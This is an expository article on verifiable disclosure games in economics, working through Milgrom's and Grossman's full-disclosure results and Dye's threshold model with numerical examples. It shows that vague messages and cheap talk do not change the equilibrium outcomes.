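# Skeptical receivers in disclosure games: why vaguer messages and cheap talk leave full or threshold disclosure unchanged

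## The disclosure game: who knows what, and what can be proved

In information economics, a disclosure game is a model in which one party, the sender, may hold evidence that bears on a decision made by another, the receiver. The sender can show the evidence or withhold it, but cannot forge it. Economists also call these models persuasion games and apply them to company accounts, product labels, lawsuits and lobbying. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives two everyday examples. A firm shows investors an audited financial statement before selling them shares, and a furnace salesman shows a householder a chart comparing the lifetime cost of one model with that of some of its competitors. Both documents may be accurate, but the investors and the householder still have to wonder what the other side left out.

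Theory makes two well-known predictions about how much evidence a sender reveals voluntarily. If the receiver knows that the sender has evidence, the sender ends up revealing everything that matters to her. If he may have none, he reveals evidence above some cutoff and hides the rest. Economists often derive these results for a sender with very few possible messages, but real speakers can also be vague or make claims that nobody can check. The question here is whether the two predictions still hold when the sender has these options.

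### Signals and messages

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. A buyer can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller has counted them, and this count is his signal, meaning what he privately knows.

A signal need not start out as a number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gives a salesman several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality, and points out that the buyer cares only about the quality she would expect if she saw them all. So one can label each signal by the belief it would produce. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, do this for a fact that is either true or false, such as whether a product is good. A seller with signal 0.7 holds evidence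 that, if shown, would lead the buyer to believe the product is good with probability 0.7.

A seller may not know what is in the box. In the game that Kartik and colleagues study, which follows a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, the sender has a signal with probability p and otherwise has none. If he has none, he cannot prove it. The buyer therefore cannot tell a seller who never opened the box from one who opened it, disliked what he found and stayed silent.

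A verifiable message is a statement that has to be true, and the models represent it as a set of signals that must contain the sender's own. "At least three apples" is the set running from 3 to 100. A seller with six apples may print it and a seller with two may not. For a box of six, the kinds of message are these:

| Kind of message | Label on the box | Who could use that label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact disclosure | "Six apples" | only a seller who has counted six |
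| Vague message | "At least three apples" | any seller who has counted three or more |
| Silence | no label | every seller, including one who never counted |
| Cheap talk | "You will love these apples" | every seller, including one who never counted |

Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send and prove nothing. Grossman's example is a doctor who tells a patient, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". This claim is too vague for a third party to check, since nobody has settled what "best" means.

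A seller could print a false number, but the models assume that lying would be unprofitable. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws, and Kartik and colleagues suppose large penalties for a reported signal that turns out to be untrue. Grossman lets the seller offer a warranty, so that the buyer of a diamond can return it if an objective party finds it lighter than promised. Grossman's buyers treat a seller who will not warrant his statement as if he had said nothing. The rule against lying applies to each statement but not to the overall impression, so the owner of a one-ounce diamond may truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce.

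The literature uses two spaces of verifiable messages. In the simple message space, a sender with signal s either discloses s exactly or stays silent. In the rich message space, he may send any closed set of signals that contains s, or stay silent. The set must be closed so that it has a lowest signal for a skeptical receiver to assume. When signals run continuously from 0 to 1, the message "at least one half" has a lowest signal, but "above one half" has none because it excludes one half itself. Milgrom notes that without such a minimum his game has no equilibrium.

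When everybody knows that the seller has counted his apples, the label "between 0 and 100 apples" is equivalent to a blank one. If he may not have counted, the two differ, because using the first label requires proof that he counted, which a seller without a signal cannot give. In the rich message space, the set of all signals is therefore a vague message like any other, and silence is the only verifiable message available to every seller.

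### What the sender wants

Milgrom's salesman earns a commission that rises with the quantity he sells. A buyer who expects quality v and buys q units at price p gets vF(q) − pq, where F is increasing and each further unit adds less than the last. She buys until vF′(q) = p. If F(q) = 2√q over the relevant quantities, then q = (v/p)², so at a price of 1 a buyer who expects quality 2 takes four units and one who expects quality 3 takes nine. The salesman therefore gains whenever she expects higher quality, whether his own data are good or bad.

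The general assumption is that a strictly higher belief gives the sender a strictly higher payoff, whatever his signal. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, makes the same assumption about the receiver's action, so the sender strictly prefers a higher action whatever evidence he has. Kartik and colleagues set the payoff equal to the receiver's belief, or to its negative for a sender who wants the belief low. With a single sender and no other source of news, the payoff doesn't need to be linear in the belief, because each message leads to one definite belief and the sender only has to know which belief is higher.

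The word "strictly" in the assumption excludes the seller of a single item at a fixed price, who stops caring about the buyer's opinion once it is good enough for her to buy. "Whatever his signal" excludes an adviser who wants his client's estimate to be close to the truth, since he wants a high estimate when the truth is high and a low one when it is low. The receiver also knows whether the sender wants a high or a low estimate, because Kartik and colleagues make everything common knowledge except the state of the world and the sender's evidence. A buyer who did not know that the seller wanted a high price would have less reason to suspect him.

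### Equilibrium

The buyer's reading of a label depends on which sellers she expects to use it, and sellers choose labels based on how they expect her to read them. The usual solution concept for such games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Rappoport's version requires each sender to choose, among the messages he can truthfully send, one that brings the reaction he likes best from the receiver. After a message that some senders use, the receiver updates her belief by Bayes' rule and then does what is best for her. After a message that nobody uses, she must still do what is best given some belief about the sender, which can be any belief that puts all its weight on senders who could have sent the message.

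Suppose a box holds 0, 3 or 6 apples with equal probability, and the buyer knows that the seller has counted them. If she expects sellers with three and sellers with six to print "at least three apples", then on reading that label she gives each count probability one half and expects 4.5 apples. (This only illustrates the updating. The pattern would not last, because a seller with six would do better to print "six apples".) Now suppose she sees the label when she expected no seller to print it. She can't use Bayes' rule, because she would have to divide by the label's probability, which is zero. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows her to divide her belief between three and six apples in any way, so she may expect anything from 3 to 6. She may not believe that the box is empty, because a seller with an empty box could not have printed the label.

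Economists say that a receiver takes a skeptical posture when she settles on the least favourable reading that the statement allows, which here is 3. For a message that no sender uses in equilibrium, the equilibrium concept permits this reading but does not require it.

In the simple message space, there is no freedom to choose what the receiver believes after an unexpected message. Only one signal is consistent with an exact disclosure, so the disclosure proves that signal whether or not the receiver expected it. Silence is always used as long as the sender may be uninformed, because a sender without a signal has nothing else to send. Kartik and colleagues build both points into their definition of equilibrium. Vague messages introduce that freedom, so anyone who claims that they change nothing has to explain how the receiver would interpret one she didn't expect.

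Milgrom uses a closely related concept, the sequential equilibrium of Kreps and Wilson. After each report, his buyer forms a conjecture that is consistent with the report but may be narrower. If she is told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, for example, she may infer that it does not exceed it by much. He also explains why the older concept of Nash equilibrium is too weak here, since it only requires each side to respond best to what the other actually does. Suppose the buyer ignores every report and always buys the same amount, and the salesman says nothing informative. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a buyer who would ignore even precise proof of quality if she saw it. It disappears once she has to act in her own interest after every report, expected or not.

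### From sets to two messages

The idea that good sellers will separate themselves by certifying their quality goes back at least to Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*. When buyers pay for average quality, above-average sellers are underpaid, and Viscusi considered certification as an alternative to their leaving the market. He described a process that "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, brought disclosure into the study of corporate takeovers, and Grossman presented his 1981 result on monopolists as a generalization of theirs. Milgrom, whose article also appeared in 1981, credited essentially the same argument to a 1980 version of Grossman's paper, and Grossman referred readers to Milgrom's 1980 discussion paper for a game-theoretic treatment.

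In both of the 1981 articles, a message is a set. Grossman's seller picks a set of qualities and states that his own is in it. Milgrom's salesman reports a closed set that contains his data, and this set may contain nothing else or may exclude nothing. Rappoport traces the later game with two messages to Dye in 1985 and to Jung and Kwon in 1988, whose sender may have no evidence and, if he has some, must show all of it or none. He remarks that this "all or nothing" disclosure greatly simplifies the analysis.

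Milgrom observed that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He proposed letting the salesman's number of data points vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but did not develop the idea. The 1981 theorems therefore deal with rich messages from a sender whom everyone knows to be informed, while Dye's model deals with simple messages from a sender who may be uninformed. Neither covers rich messages from such a sender.

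### The claim

Kartik and colleagues address that combination in footnote 12 of their August 2019 draft, where they explain why they lose nothing by giving each sender the simple message space. Because the senders' preferences are monotonic, they write, standard "skeptical posture" arguments imply that the results would stay the same with a richer message space, for instance one in which a sender who holds a signal may send any set of signals that contains his own. Allowing cheap talk would not matter either, since it "cannot be influential in equilibrium". Messages are influential when at least two of those in use lead the receiver to different beliefs or actions. Kartik and colleagues call the arguments standard and give no proof in the footnote.

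The published version, *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021), omits the footnote. It replaces the disclosure game with a model in which an agent decides whether to take a costly test, and its conclusion refers readers interested in disclosure to the 2019 draft. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, January 2026) returns to the game, and its footnote 5 repeats the claim in nearly the same words. In both the 2019 and 2026 drafts, a sender may also pay a cost to disclose or conceal. These costs raise separate difficulties that are discussed later, and the sender pays neither cost until then.

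The claim that vaguer messages and cheap talk leave the results unchanged could mean two things. The first is that any equilibrium outcome of the simple game remains an equilibrium outcome when the sender gains these messages. Proving this requires only one suitable way for the receiver to interpret the new messages, so her freedom in interpreting unused messages helps. The second is that no new outcomes appear. Here the same freedom makes the proof harder, because the argument must cover every interpretation she might adopt. This second claim is substantive because, as Rappoport notes, perfect Bayesian equilibrium without further restrictions allows many equilibria in general models of evidence and places very little restriction on their outcomes. Milgrom's theorem on full disclosure establishes the second, more demanding claim, since it holds at every sequential equilibrium of his game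 with sets.

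## Full disclosure: Milgrom's skeptical buyer

Milgrom proved his theorem for a salesman who holds N pieces of data about a product, such as N test results. His signal x is the full file of results. A report S is a closed, nonempty set of possible files that must include the true one. If he shows every result, he reports {x}, the set containing only his own file. If he shows two results out of three, he reports the set of all files with those two results and any third result. Withholding a result is therefore one way of sending a vague message. The buyer knows that something is missing because, in this model, she knows N.

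After a report S, the buyer forms a conjecture c(S), a nonempty subset of S containing the files she still thinks possible, and buys b(S) units. Writing r(x) for the report that the salesman makes with file x, a sequential equilibrium consists of b, r and c that together satisfy three conditions:

- (i) For every possible report S, b(S) maximizes the buyer's expected payoff, given that the true file lies in c(S).
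- (ii) For every file x, r(x) brings the salesman the largest purchase he can get with a report that contains x.
- (iii) For every report S that the salesman makes with at least one file, c(S) is the set of files with which he makes it.

A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy (ii) and (iii), but it has to satisfy (i) only for reports the salesman actually makes. This difference matters a good deal, as a simple example shows.

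### Four qualities

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The salesman knows the quality, the buyer knows that he knows it, and she pays a price equal to the quality she expects. Without any information, she pays 2.5.

In the Nash equilibrium where the buyer ignores all reports, she would pay 2.5 whatever the label said, and the salesman never prints one. Under condition (i), her conjecture after seeing "exactly 4" must be a nonempty subset of {4}, even though she never expects to see that label. The only such subset is {4}, so she would pay 4. A salesman with quality 4 would then print the label, so this is no longer an equilibrium.

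An exact label brings the salesman a price equal to the quality it states. If he never disclosed anything, silence would bring him 2.5, so he would do better to disclose a quality of 3 or 4. But then silence would mean a quality of 1 or 2, worth 1.5 on average, so he would do better to disclose a quality of 2 as well. Silence then means a quality of 1 and brings a price of 1, so the salesman with quality 1 gets the same price whether he discloses or not. This is the unraveling argument.

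With a continuous range of qualities, the rounds never end. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, considers students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 disclose, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather disclose. The silent students then average 2.45, and in the next round 2.225. Each round halves the remaining distance to 2.0 without closing it. The rounds are steps in reasoning rather than events in time, so it matters only where they could stop. Smith settles this with a short proof for a firm that can disclose its value or stay silent. If investors pay P for a silent firm, every firm worth more than P discloses, so silent firms are worth at most P. With a continuous range of values, their average is below P unless P is the lowest possible value. Since investors pay that average,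 P must be the lowest possible value.

Smith's firm and students have only the simple message space. With four possible qualities, the rich message space has fifteen labels, one for each nonempty combination of the numbers 1 to 4, and the salesman can print any label that includes the true quality. The label with all four numbers proves nothing, so here it is the same as silence.

The salesman may print "at least 2" if the quality is 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the buyer takes this label at face value and pays the average, 3. A salesman with quality 4 will not use it, because he can prove 4 and get more. With quality 3 he is indifferent, and with quality 2 he gains a full unit by using it. The label therefore comes from quality 2 and at most some of quality 3, so it is worth at most 2.5. At that price a salesman with quality 3 prefers to prove his quality, which leaves only quality 2.

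The label "2 or 4" works in the same way, although it leaves out 3. The average is again 3, and at this price only a salesman with quality 2 wants to use the label. A more cautious buyer might put a probability of just 10% on quality 4 and pay 2.2. But at 2.2, still only the salesman with quality 2 wants to use the label, so her 10% is wrong and she can only pay 2.

| Label | Qualities that permit it | Their average | Qualities for which the salesman gains if she pays the average | Price a skeptical buyer pays |
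|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| "At most 3" | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "At least 2" | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "2 or 4" | 2, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "At least 3" | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

### Proposition 6

Checking labels one at a time could miss an equilibrium in which the salesman uses several vague labels at once and the buyer interprets all the others in odd ways. Milgrom's Proposition 6 rules this out by showing that the salesman uses a strategy of full disclosure at every sequential equilibrium of the sales encounter. Milgrom calls a strategy one of full disclosure if, after the report r(x), the buyer purchases exactly what she would have purchased if she had seen the whole file x.

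For the proof, let v(x) be the quality the buyer would expect if she saw the file x, and let V(S) be the quality she expects after the report S.

1. The salesman can always report {x}. This set has only one nonempty subset, so the buyer's conjecture is correct and V({x}) = v(x). By condition (ii), his equilibrium report r(x) brings at least as large a purchase as {x} would. A buyer who expects less buys less, so V(r(x)) ≥ v(x) for every file. In other words, he never gets less than his file is worth.

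2. By condition (iii), the buyer knows which files lead to each report in use, so V(S) for such a report is the average of v over those files. Averaging over all reports therefore gives the average of v over all files, which is simply the quality that she expected at the outset. She may overestimate some products, but only if she underestimates others.

3. By step 1, V(r(x)) is never below v(x), and by step 2 the two have the same average. If V(r(x)) were higher for some files, and these had positive probability, then its average would be higher too. Hence V(r(x)) = v(x), except possibly for files with total probability zero.

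In the example with four qualities, the four equally likely prices must average 2.5, so they sum to 10. No price can be lower than the product's quality, and the qualities also sum to 10. The prices must therefore be 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The salesman can still make the same report about different products, but only if the buyer values them equally. This may be true of a product that did well on the first test and badly on the second and one with the opposite results. He cannot pool products that she values differently, because she would then value the better one at less than it is worth. The result holds for any commission that rises with the quantity sold, because the proof averages the buyer's beliefs and not the salesman's earnings.

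The proof's only assumptions about how the buyer interprets reports are that she takes an exact disclosure for what it is and is right on average about the reports she actually receives. Proposition 6 therefore holds however she would interpret a vague report that no salesman makes, which is why it can show that vague messages add no new outcomes. The proof does need the salesman to be able to report {x} whatever his file contains. If the buyer can take in only some of the N results, the salesman no longer has this option, and Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which he reports the most favorable ones.

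### What skepticism does, and why the buyer has no choice

Proposition 6 shows only that any equilibrium must have full disclosure, and its proof doesn't use the buyer's skepticism. Skepticism helps show that an equilibrium exists. Suppose the buyer takes every label to mean the lowest quality on it. A salesman with quality 3 can truthfully print only labels that include 3, so the lowest number on his label is at most 3, and he can get no more than that. "Exactly 3" brings him 3, so he may as well print it. The same reasoning applies to every other quality. The buyer's conjectures about the exact labels are correct, and her prices are the best response to her conjectures. All three equilibrium conditions hold, so skepticism is enough to support full disclosure.

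Milgrom notes that a less suspicious buyer could not support full disclosure. At a sequential equilibrium, her conjecture c(S) gives the lowest expected quality that any subset of S allows. He omits the proof, but it is short when there are finitely many files. For any report S, whether or not any salesman makes it, let x be the worst file in S. By Proposition 6, the buyer expects exactly v(x) from a salesman with file x. If V(S) were higher than v(x), he would report S instead, which contradicts condition (ii). V(S) cannot be lower, because the buyer's conjecture can only include files in S, and none of them is worse than x. So V(S) = v(x).

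A kinder reading of any set would thus attract the salesman with the worst file in it. The rule that c(S) must lie within S would by itself let the buyer read an unexpected "at least 2" as 2, 3 or 4. She must still be skeptical and read it as 2, because no other reading is compatible with the salesman choosing the best report available to him. This proof depends on full disclosure, however. The salesman with the worst file is tempted by any price above v(x) only because he currently gets v(x). If he could get more some other way, a slightly kinder reading would not tempt him.

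The buyer's skepticism determines the prices but not which label the salesman prints. If the buyer pays 2 for any label on which 2 is the lowest number, the salesman with quality 2 can print "exactly 2", "2 or 3", "2 or 4" or "at least 2". With quality 1 he has eight labels, with quality 3 he has two, and with quality 4 only one. This makes 8 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 64 reporting strategies, not counting those in which he picks his label at random. Each is part of an equilibrium in which the four qualities sell for 1, 2, 3 and 4. The simple message space has only two such strategies, which differ in whether the salesman with quality 1 discloses it or stays silent, and they lead to the same prices.

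Grossman also noticed that a vague statement can reveal a seller's exact quality. If buyers are convinced that only a seller of one particular quality would say "my quality is at least this much", they learn his quality even though the statement literally allows for higher ones.

### Why there must be a worst case

Milgrom's game has no sequential equilibrium without a worst case for the skeptical buyer to assume. Suppose quality can be any positive number but not zero, and the salesman says nothing. Whatever the buyer conjectures, she expects some positive quality, perhaps 0.1. A salesman whose product is worth less than 0.1 then prefers silence to proof and gets more than his product is worth, which Proposition 6 rules out. If she lowers her estimate to 0.01, the same problem arises with products worth less than 0.01. An estimate of zero would remove the salesman's reason to stay silent,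 but she cannot justify it because no product has quality zero.

Requiring reports to be closed sets does not solve this problem, because the set of all possible files is itself closed and still contains no file with the lowest value. With finitely many qualities, there is always a lowest one. For the general case, Milgrom's sufficient condition for an equilibrium to exist is that the probability density of the data is continuous and has compact support, meaning that the possible data lie in a closed and bounded range. This prevents the buyer's worst case from being a limit that no actual file reaches.

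### Grossman's monopolist

Grossman's version of the argument uses a slightly different concept of equilibrium. His seller is a monopolist who wants the highest price he can get for a single item. The buyer buys one unit or none, and her willingness to pay is the price at which buying gives her the same expected utility as not buying. She may dislike risk, so her willingness to pay need not equal the average quality. Grossman ranks the qualities by what she would pay for each if she were certain of it, so p₁ < p₂ < p₃ and so on.

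His proof begins as Milgrom's does. A seller of quality i can always disclose his exact quality and receive pᵢ, so whatever he does disclose must bring him at least pᵢ. Suppose sellers of several different qualities made the same disclosure. They would all receive the same price, which would have to be at least what the best of them could get by disclosing his exact quality. A buyer who paid this much would at best break even if the item had the highest quality in the group, and she would lose otherwise. On average she would be worse off than if she bought nothing, so she would not pay it. Sellers of different qualities therefore cannot share a disclosure. This version compares utilities where Milgrom's compares average qualities, and it works for a risk-averse buyer.

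Grossman also explains informally how the buyer would reason. Suppose the seller discloses only that his quality is q₃, q₆ or q₇. The buyer first rules out q₇, because a seller with q₇ would have disclosed exactly that and received more. She then rules out q₆ for the same reason, which leaves q₃. Likewise, "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". This argument removes the better sellers one by one from the top, whereas the proof that skepticism is unavoidable starts from the worst seller and the price that would draw him in. Both lead to the same reading.

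Grossman contrasts this with signaling models such as Michael Spence's, in which many sellers compete and consumers learn about quality from the relationship between quality and the contracts on offer. With a single seller, consumers cannot learn this way. The monopolist keeps to the equilibrium because of what consumers would conclude if he departed from it, which is why the interpretation of messages that nobody sends matters so much in Grossman's model.

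Grossman's interest was partly legal. Some laws forbid sellers to lie, others require them to disclose particular facts, and he wanted to know what the second kind adds to the first. He thought the answer fairly obvious where new sellers can enter the market freely, since good sellers would then distinguish themselves from bad ones. A monopolist with a new product seemed a harder case, because buyers know little about the product and have no competitor to turn to. If disclosure costs nothing and buyers can check it for free, his result implies that even here a disclosure requirement adds nothing to a ban on lying, since the monopolist already reveals everything that affects what buyers will pay. How far this applies to actual markets depends on whether buyers draw these inferences and on what it costs to make and check the statements.

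### The phrase "skeptical posture"

Grossman described this way of reading a vague statement when he wrote that consumers expect a seller's quality "to be the poorest possible consistent with his disclosure". Milgrom called the buyer's attitude one of "extreme skepticism", and Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, speak of "a sophisticated skepticism". They find that a decisionmaker may not need competition among the parties who inform her if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and about what those parties want. An unsophisticated decisionmaker generally cannot rely on competition alone.

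The least favorable reading can be the highest number a label allows. If buyers prefer less fat, a skeptical buyer interprets the label "not more than 30% fat" as exactly 30%.

Escudé (2023), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, formalizes the idea by calling a receiver "maximally skeptical" if, after each message, she believes she faces the lowest type of sender who could have sent it. In their footnote, Kartik and colleagues use the phrase "skeptical posture" for the case of a sender who may have no evidence. Proposition 6 does not cover this case, because the first step of its proof requires every sender to be able to prove what he knows, and a sender without a signal cannot prove that he has none.

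## Threshold disclosure, and why vague messages do not move the threshold

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that investors' doubt about whether a manager has any news can lead him to withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied the same situation. The sender in these models has only the simple message space, but allowing vague messages leads back to the same result.

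### A sender who may know nothing

As before, p is the probability that the sender has a signal s. The average signal is μ, and F(t) is the probability that a signal lies below t. If the sender discloses s, the receiver's belief is s. If he stays silent, she holds the silence belief η, which cannot depend on a signal she has not seen. He therefore discloses signals above η and hides those below it.

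Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, call this step trivial when there is one signal and one date. In their model, a manager may learn two signals over two periods. A cutoff rule then needs extra conditions, because a manager with a better signal also expects a higher payoff from waiting.

If the receiver expects a cutoff t, two groups of senders are silent: those without a signal, and those hiding a signal below t. She has no reason to think the first group better or worse than average, so she values them at μ. She values the second group at A(t), the average of the signals below t. Weighting the groups by their size gives

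η(t) = [(1 − p)μ + pF(t)A(t)] / [1 − p + pF(t)].

The denominator is the total probability of silence. In equilibrium, a sender whose signal is exactly t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so η(t) = t.

Full disclosure cannot satisfy this condition. If every sender with a signal disclosed it, only senders without one would stay silent, and the receiver would believe μ after silence. A sender with a signal below μ would then prefer to say nothing.

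Now let signals be uniform on [0,1], so that μ = 1/2, F(t) = t and A(t) = t/2. The condition η(t) = t becomes pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and its positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

When p = 3/4, the square root is 1/2 and the cutoff is 1/3. The sender discloses every signal above 1/3, and when the receiver hears nothing, her estimate is 1/3.

Unraveling therefore stops well above zero, because senders who really have nothing to show keep up the average among those who stay silent. With p = 3/4, silence is worth 0.5 if nobody discloses, 0.35 after the first round and 0.334 after the second, and it settles at 1/3.

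The cutoff falls quite slowly as p rises:

| Probability that the sender has a signal | Cutoff | Probability of silence | Share of silent senders who are hiding a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

Even when 99 senders in 100 have a signal, those with the lowest 9% of signals hide them. The receiver knows that nine in ten silent senders are hiding a signal, but she cannot tell which ones have no signal to disclose. In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang describes investors in this model as skeptical about silence, though not extremely so.

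The cutoff of 1/3 means one third of the way up the range of signals, so it applies to any uniform distribution. For grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, it would be about 2.67. Smith proves that when values are normally distributed, the probability of disclosure likewise doesn't depend on the mean or variance. For normal distributions with p = 3/4, the cutoff is always about 0.55 standard deviations below the mean. He concludes that if investors already know which firms are more profitable, this theory gives little support to the idea that those firms disclose more.

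### Why there is only one cutoff

Raising the expected cutoff a little adds senders with signals just above t to the silent group. Like a new grade added to a student's average, they pull η down if t is below it and push it up if t is above it. Kartik and colleagues show this by differentiating the formula. With f for the density of signals,

η′(t) = pf(t)[t − η(t)] / [1 − p + pF(t)].

The curve η(t) starts at μ, falls while it is above the line η = t, and rises once it is below. In the uniform example, it equals 0.35 at a cutoff of 0.2, 1/3 at a cutoff of 1/3, and 0.35 again at a cutoff of 0.5. It can't cross the line a second time, because it would have to cross from below, which requires a slope of at least one, and its slope is zero wherever it meets the line.

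Smith gives a different proof that uses no calculus. Suppose there were two equilibria, with cutoffs t and a higher t′. Senders without a signal or with signals below t would get t′ instead of t in the second equilibrium, since the belief after silence equals the cutoff. Senders with a signal s between t and t′ would get t′ instead of s. Senders above t′ would disclose in both equilibria and get the same belief. The average belief would therefore be higher in the second equilibrium, but it must equal μ in both, so there can't be two.

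The equilibrium cutoff also minimizes η(t). Guttman and colleagues credit this "minimum principle" to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, and extend it to arbitrary groups of informed and uninformed senders. For any set of signals the receiver expects senders to hide, removing signals above the average among silent senders lowers that average, as does adding signals below it. Repeating this leads to the cutoff rule, so no other disclosure rule would make silence look worse. When the sender may know nothing, 1/3 is therefore the most skeptical estimate the receiver can form from silence under Bayes' rule.

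Jung and Kwon point out that a manager who withholds information can later reveal that he did so. In the uniform example, suppose a manager has a signal of 0.25 and stays silent, and investors then learn from another source, to everyone's surprise, that the value is below one half. The cutoff falls from 1/3 to 1/6, so the manager now wants to disclose his signal to show that the news is not as bad as investors fear. Disclosing it reveals that he had been hiding it.

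### Costs of disclosing and costs of hiding

A sender may also stay silent because disclosure is costly. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews this explanation, which Verrecchia proposed in 1983. He considers giving away proprietary information the most compelling cost. Some firms stay silent even though investors know that a silent firm probably has worse news than one that discloses. Verrecchia notes that doubt about whether the manager knows anything works like a disclosure cost, because it also makes silence weaker evidence of bad news.

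Let disclosure cost the sender c. A sender with signal s now gets s − c if he discloses and η if he does not, so the cutoff satisfies

t − c = η(t).

If the sender certainly has a signal, silence gives him A(t). With uniform signals, the cutoff t solves t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. A disclosure cost of 0.10 gives a cutoff of 0.20, and the receiver's belief after silence is 0.10. A sender with signal 0.20 gets 0.10 whether or not he discloses. If c is one half or more, nobody discloses.

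The sender doesn't gain from this on average. The receiver's beliefs still average 0.5, and the sender pays 0.10 whenever his signal is above 0.20, so his expected loss is 0.08. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose.

A disclosure cost can also produce several equilibria. Suppose a product is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the seller knows which, and proof costs 0.5. If buyers expect good sellers to offer proof, silence is worth 0, so a good seller offers proof and keeps 0.5 after paying for it. If buyers expect good sellers to be silent, silence is worth 0.8, so a good seller stays silent. Smith gives a condition that rules this out for continuous signals. When the distribution is log-concave, as the normal and uniform distributions are, A(t) rises more slowly than t, and a sender who is known to be informed has only one cutoff.

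Senders can also be penalized for hiding information. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. They model such a penalty as a negative c, a reward for disclosing. With p = 3/4, a penalty of 0.10 for hiding a signal lowers the cutoff from 0.33 to 0.24, while a disclosure cost of 0.10 raises it to 0.44. The receiver's belief after silence is 0.34 in both cases. A penalty of one half or more would lead to full disclosure.

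Smith suggests that each explanation fits different cases. When firms redact contracts that they have to file with the American securities regulator, a disclosure cost is the likelier reason, because everyone knows that the information exists. A drug company's trial results can determine whether the firm succeeds or fails, but they arrive at unknown times, so investors can't be sure that a silent company has any.

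### Vague messages: the old outcome survives

Real companies have more than two messages. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, point out that a manager can forecast earnings of exactly $1.00 per share, between $0.90 and $1.10, or above $1.00. We now give the sender the rich message space. Every vague message costs c, as exact disclosure does, and silence is free. A sender without a signal can still only be silent.

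In the model of Hummel and colleagues, silence and the set of all signals are the same message. Here they are separate, but this does not affect the outcome.

Any equilibrium of the simple game, with cutoff t and silence belief η, remains an equilibrium when senders can also send vague messages. Suppose everyone behaves as before and the receiver reads any vague message as the lowest signal in it. As with Milgrom's salesman, the receiver's belief after a vague message is then at most the sender's own signal s. The sender gets at most s − c, which he can get by disclosing s exactly, so he has no reason to be vague. Since nobody sends a vague message, the silence belief is unchanged.

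This is the "skeptical posture" argument that Kartik and colleagues mention in their footnote. It leaves open whether a more generous reading could produce a new outcome.

### Vague messages: no new outcome appears

In any equilibrium of the game with vague messages, let η be the receiver's belief after silence and b(m) her belief after message m. We place no restriction on how she interprets messages that nobody sends.

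1. A sender with signal s can always prove it exactly and get s − c. If he sends m instead, then b(m) − c is at least s − c, so b(m) is at least s. The cost cancels because it is the same for both messages.

2. Only senders with a signal can send m, so b(m) is the average signal of the senders who use it. By step 1, it is also at least as high as each of their signals. An average can't be as high as every number in a group unless the numbers are all equal. So all the senders who use m have the same signal, except perhaps for a group with total probability zero, and the receiver learns what it is.

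3. A sender who proves anything, exactly or vaguely, therefore gets s − c. A silent one gets η. He chooses the better of the two, so his payoff is the larger of s − c and η.

4. Senders with signals below η + c are then silent, and those with signals above it are not. The receiver who hears nothing faces the same mixture as in the simple game with cutoff t = η + c. Her belief must satisfy t − c = η(t), which is the equation we started with.

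Every equilibrium with vague messages thus has the same cutoff, beliefs and payoffs as some equilibrium of the simple game. Vague messages therefore add no new cutoffs, and when the simple game has only one, as it does when c is zero or negative, the game with vague messages has only that one too.

The proof resembles the one for Milgrom's Proposition 6, but it averages only over senders who use the same vague message. Milgrom could average over all reports because each seller could prove what his evidence was worth. The argument does not cover silence. Some silent senders have no signal to disclose, so a hidden signal can still be valued at more than it is worth.

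In the example with p = 3/4 and no costs, suppose the receiver estimates the signal at 0.4 when she hears "at least 0.2", because she expects senders with signals from 0.2 to 0.6 to say it. Senders with signals above 0.4 would rather prove them, so only those between 0.2 and 0.4 want to use the message. Their average signal is 0.3. If she lowers her estimate to 0.3, they all prefer silence, which is worth 1/3, to the message. So nobody uses it.

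Hummel and colleagues, whose sender also has rich messages and may know nothing, reach a matching result for a broader class of preferences. If his ideal action responds less than half as strongly to the signal as the receiver's does, and the two never agree on the best action, the equilibrium is unique. The sender discloses exactly on one side of a cutoff and is silent on the other. Dye's manager, who always wants the highest price, is a special case. (If there is a signal at which both sides want the same action, vague messages can create new equilibria.)

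### How skeptical the receiver has to be

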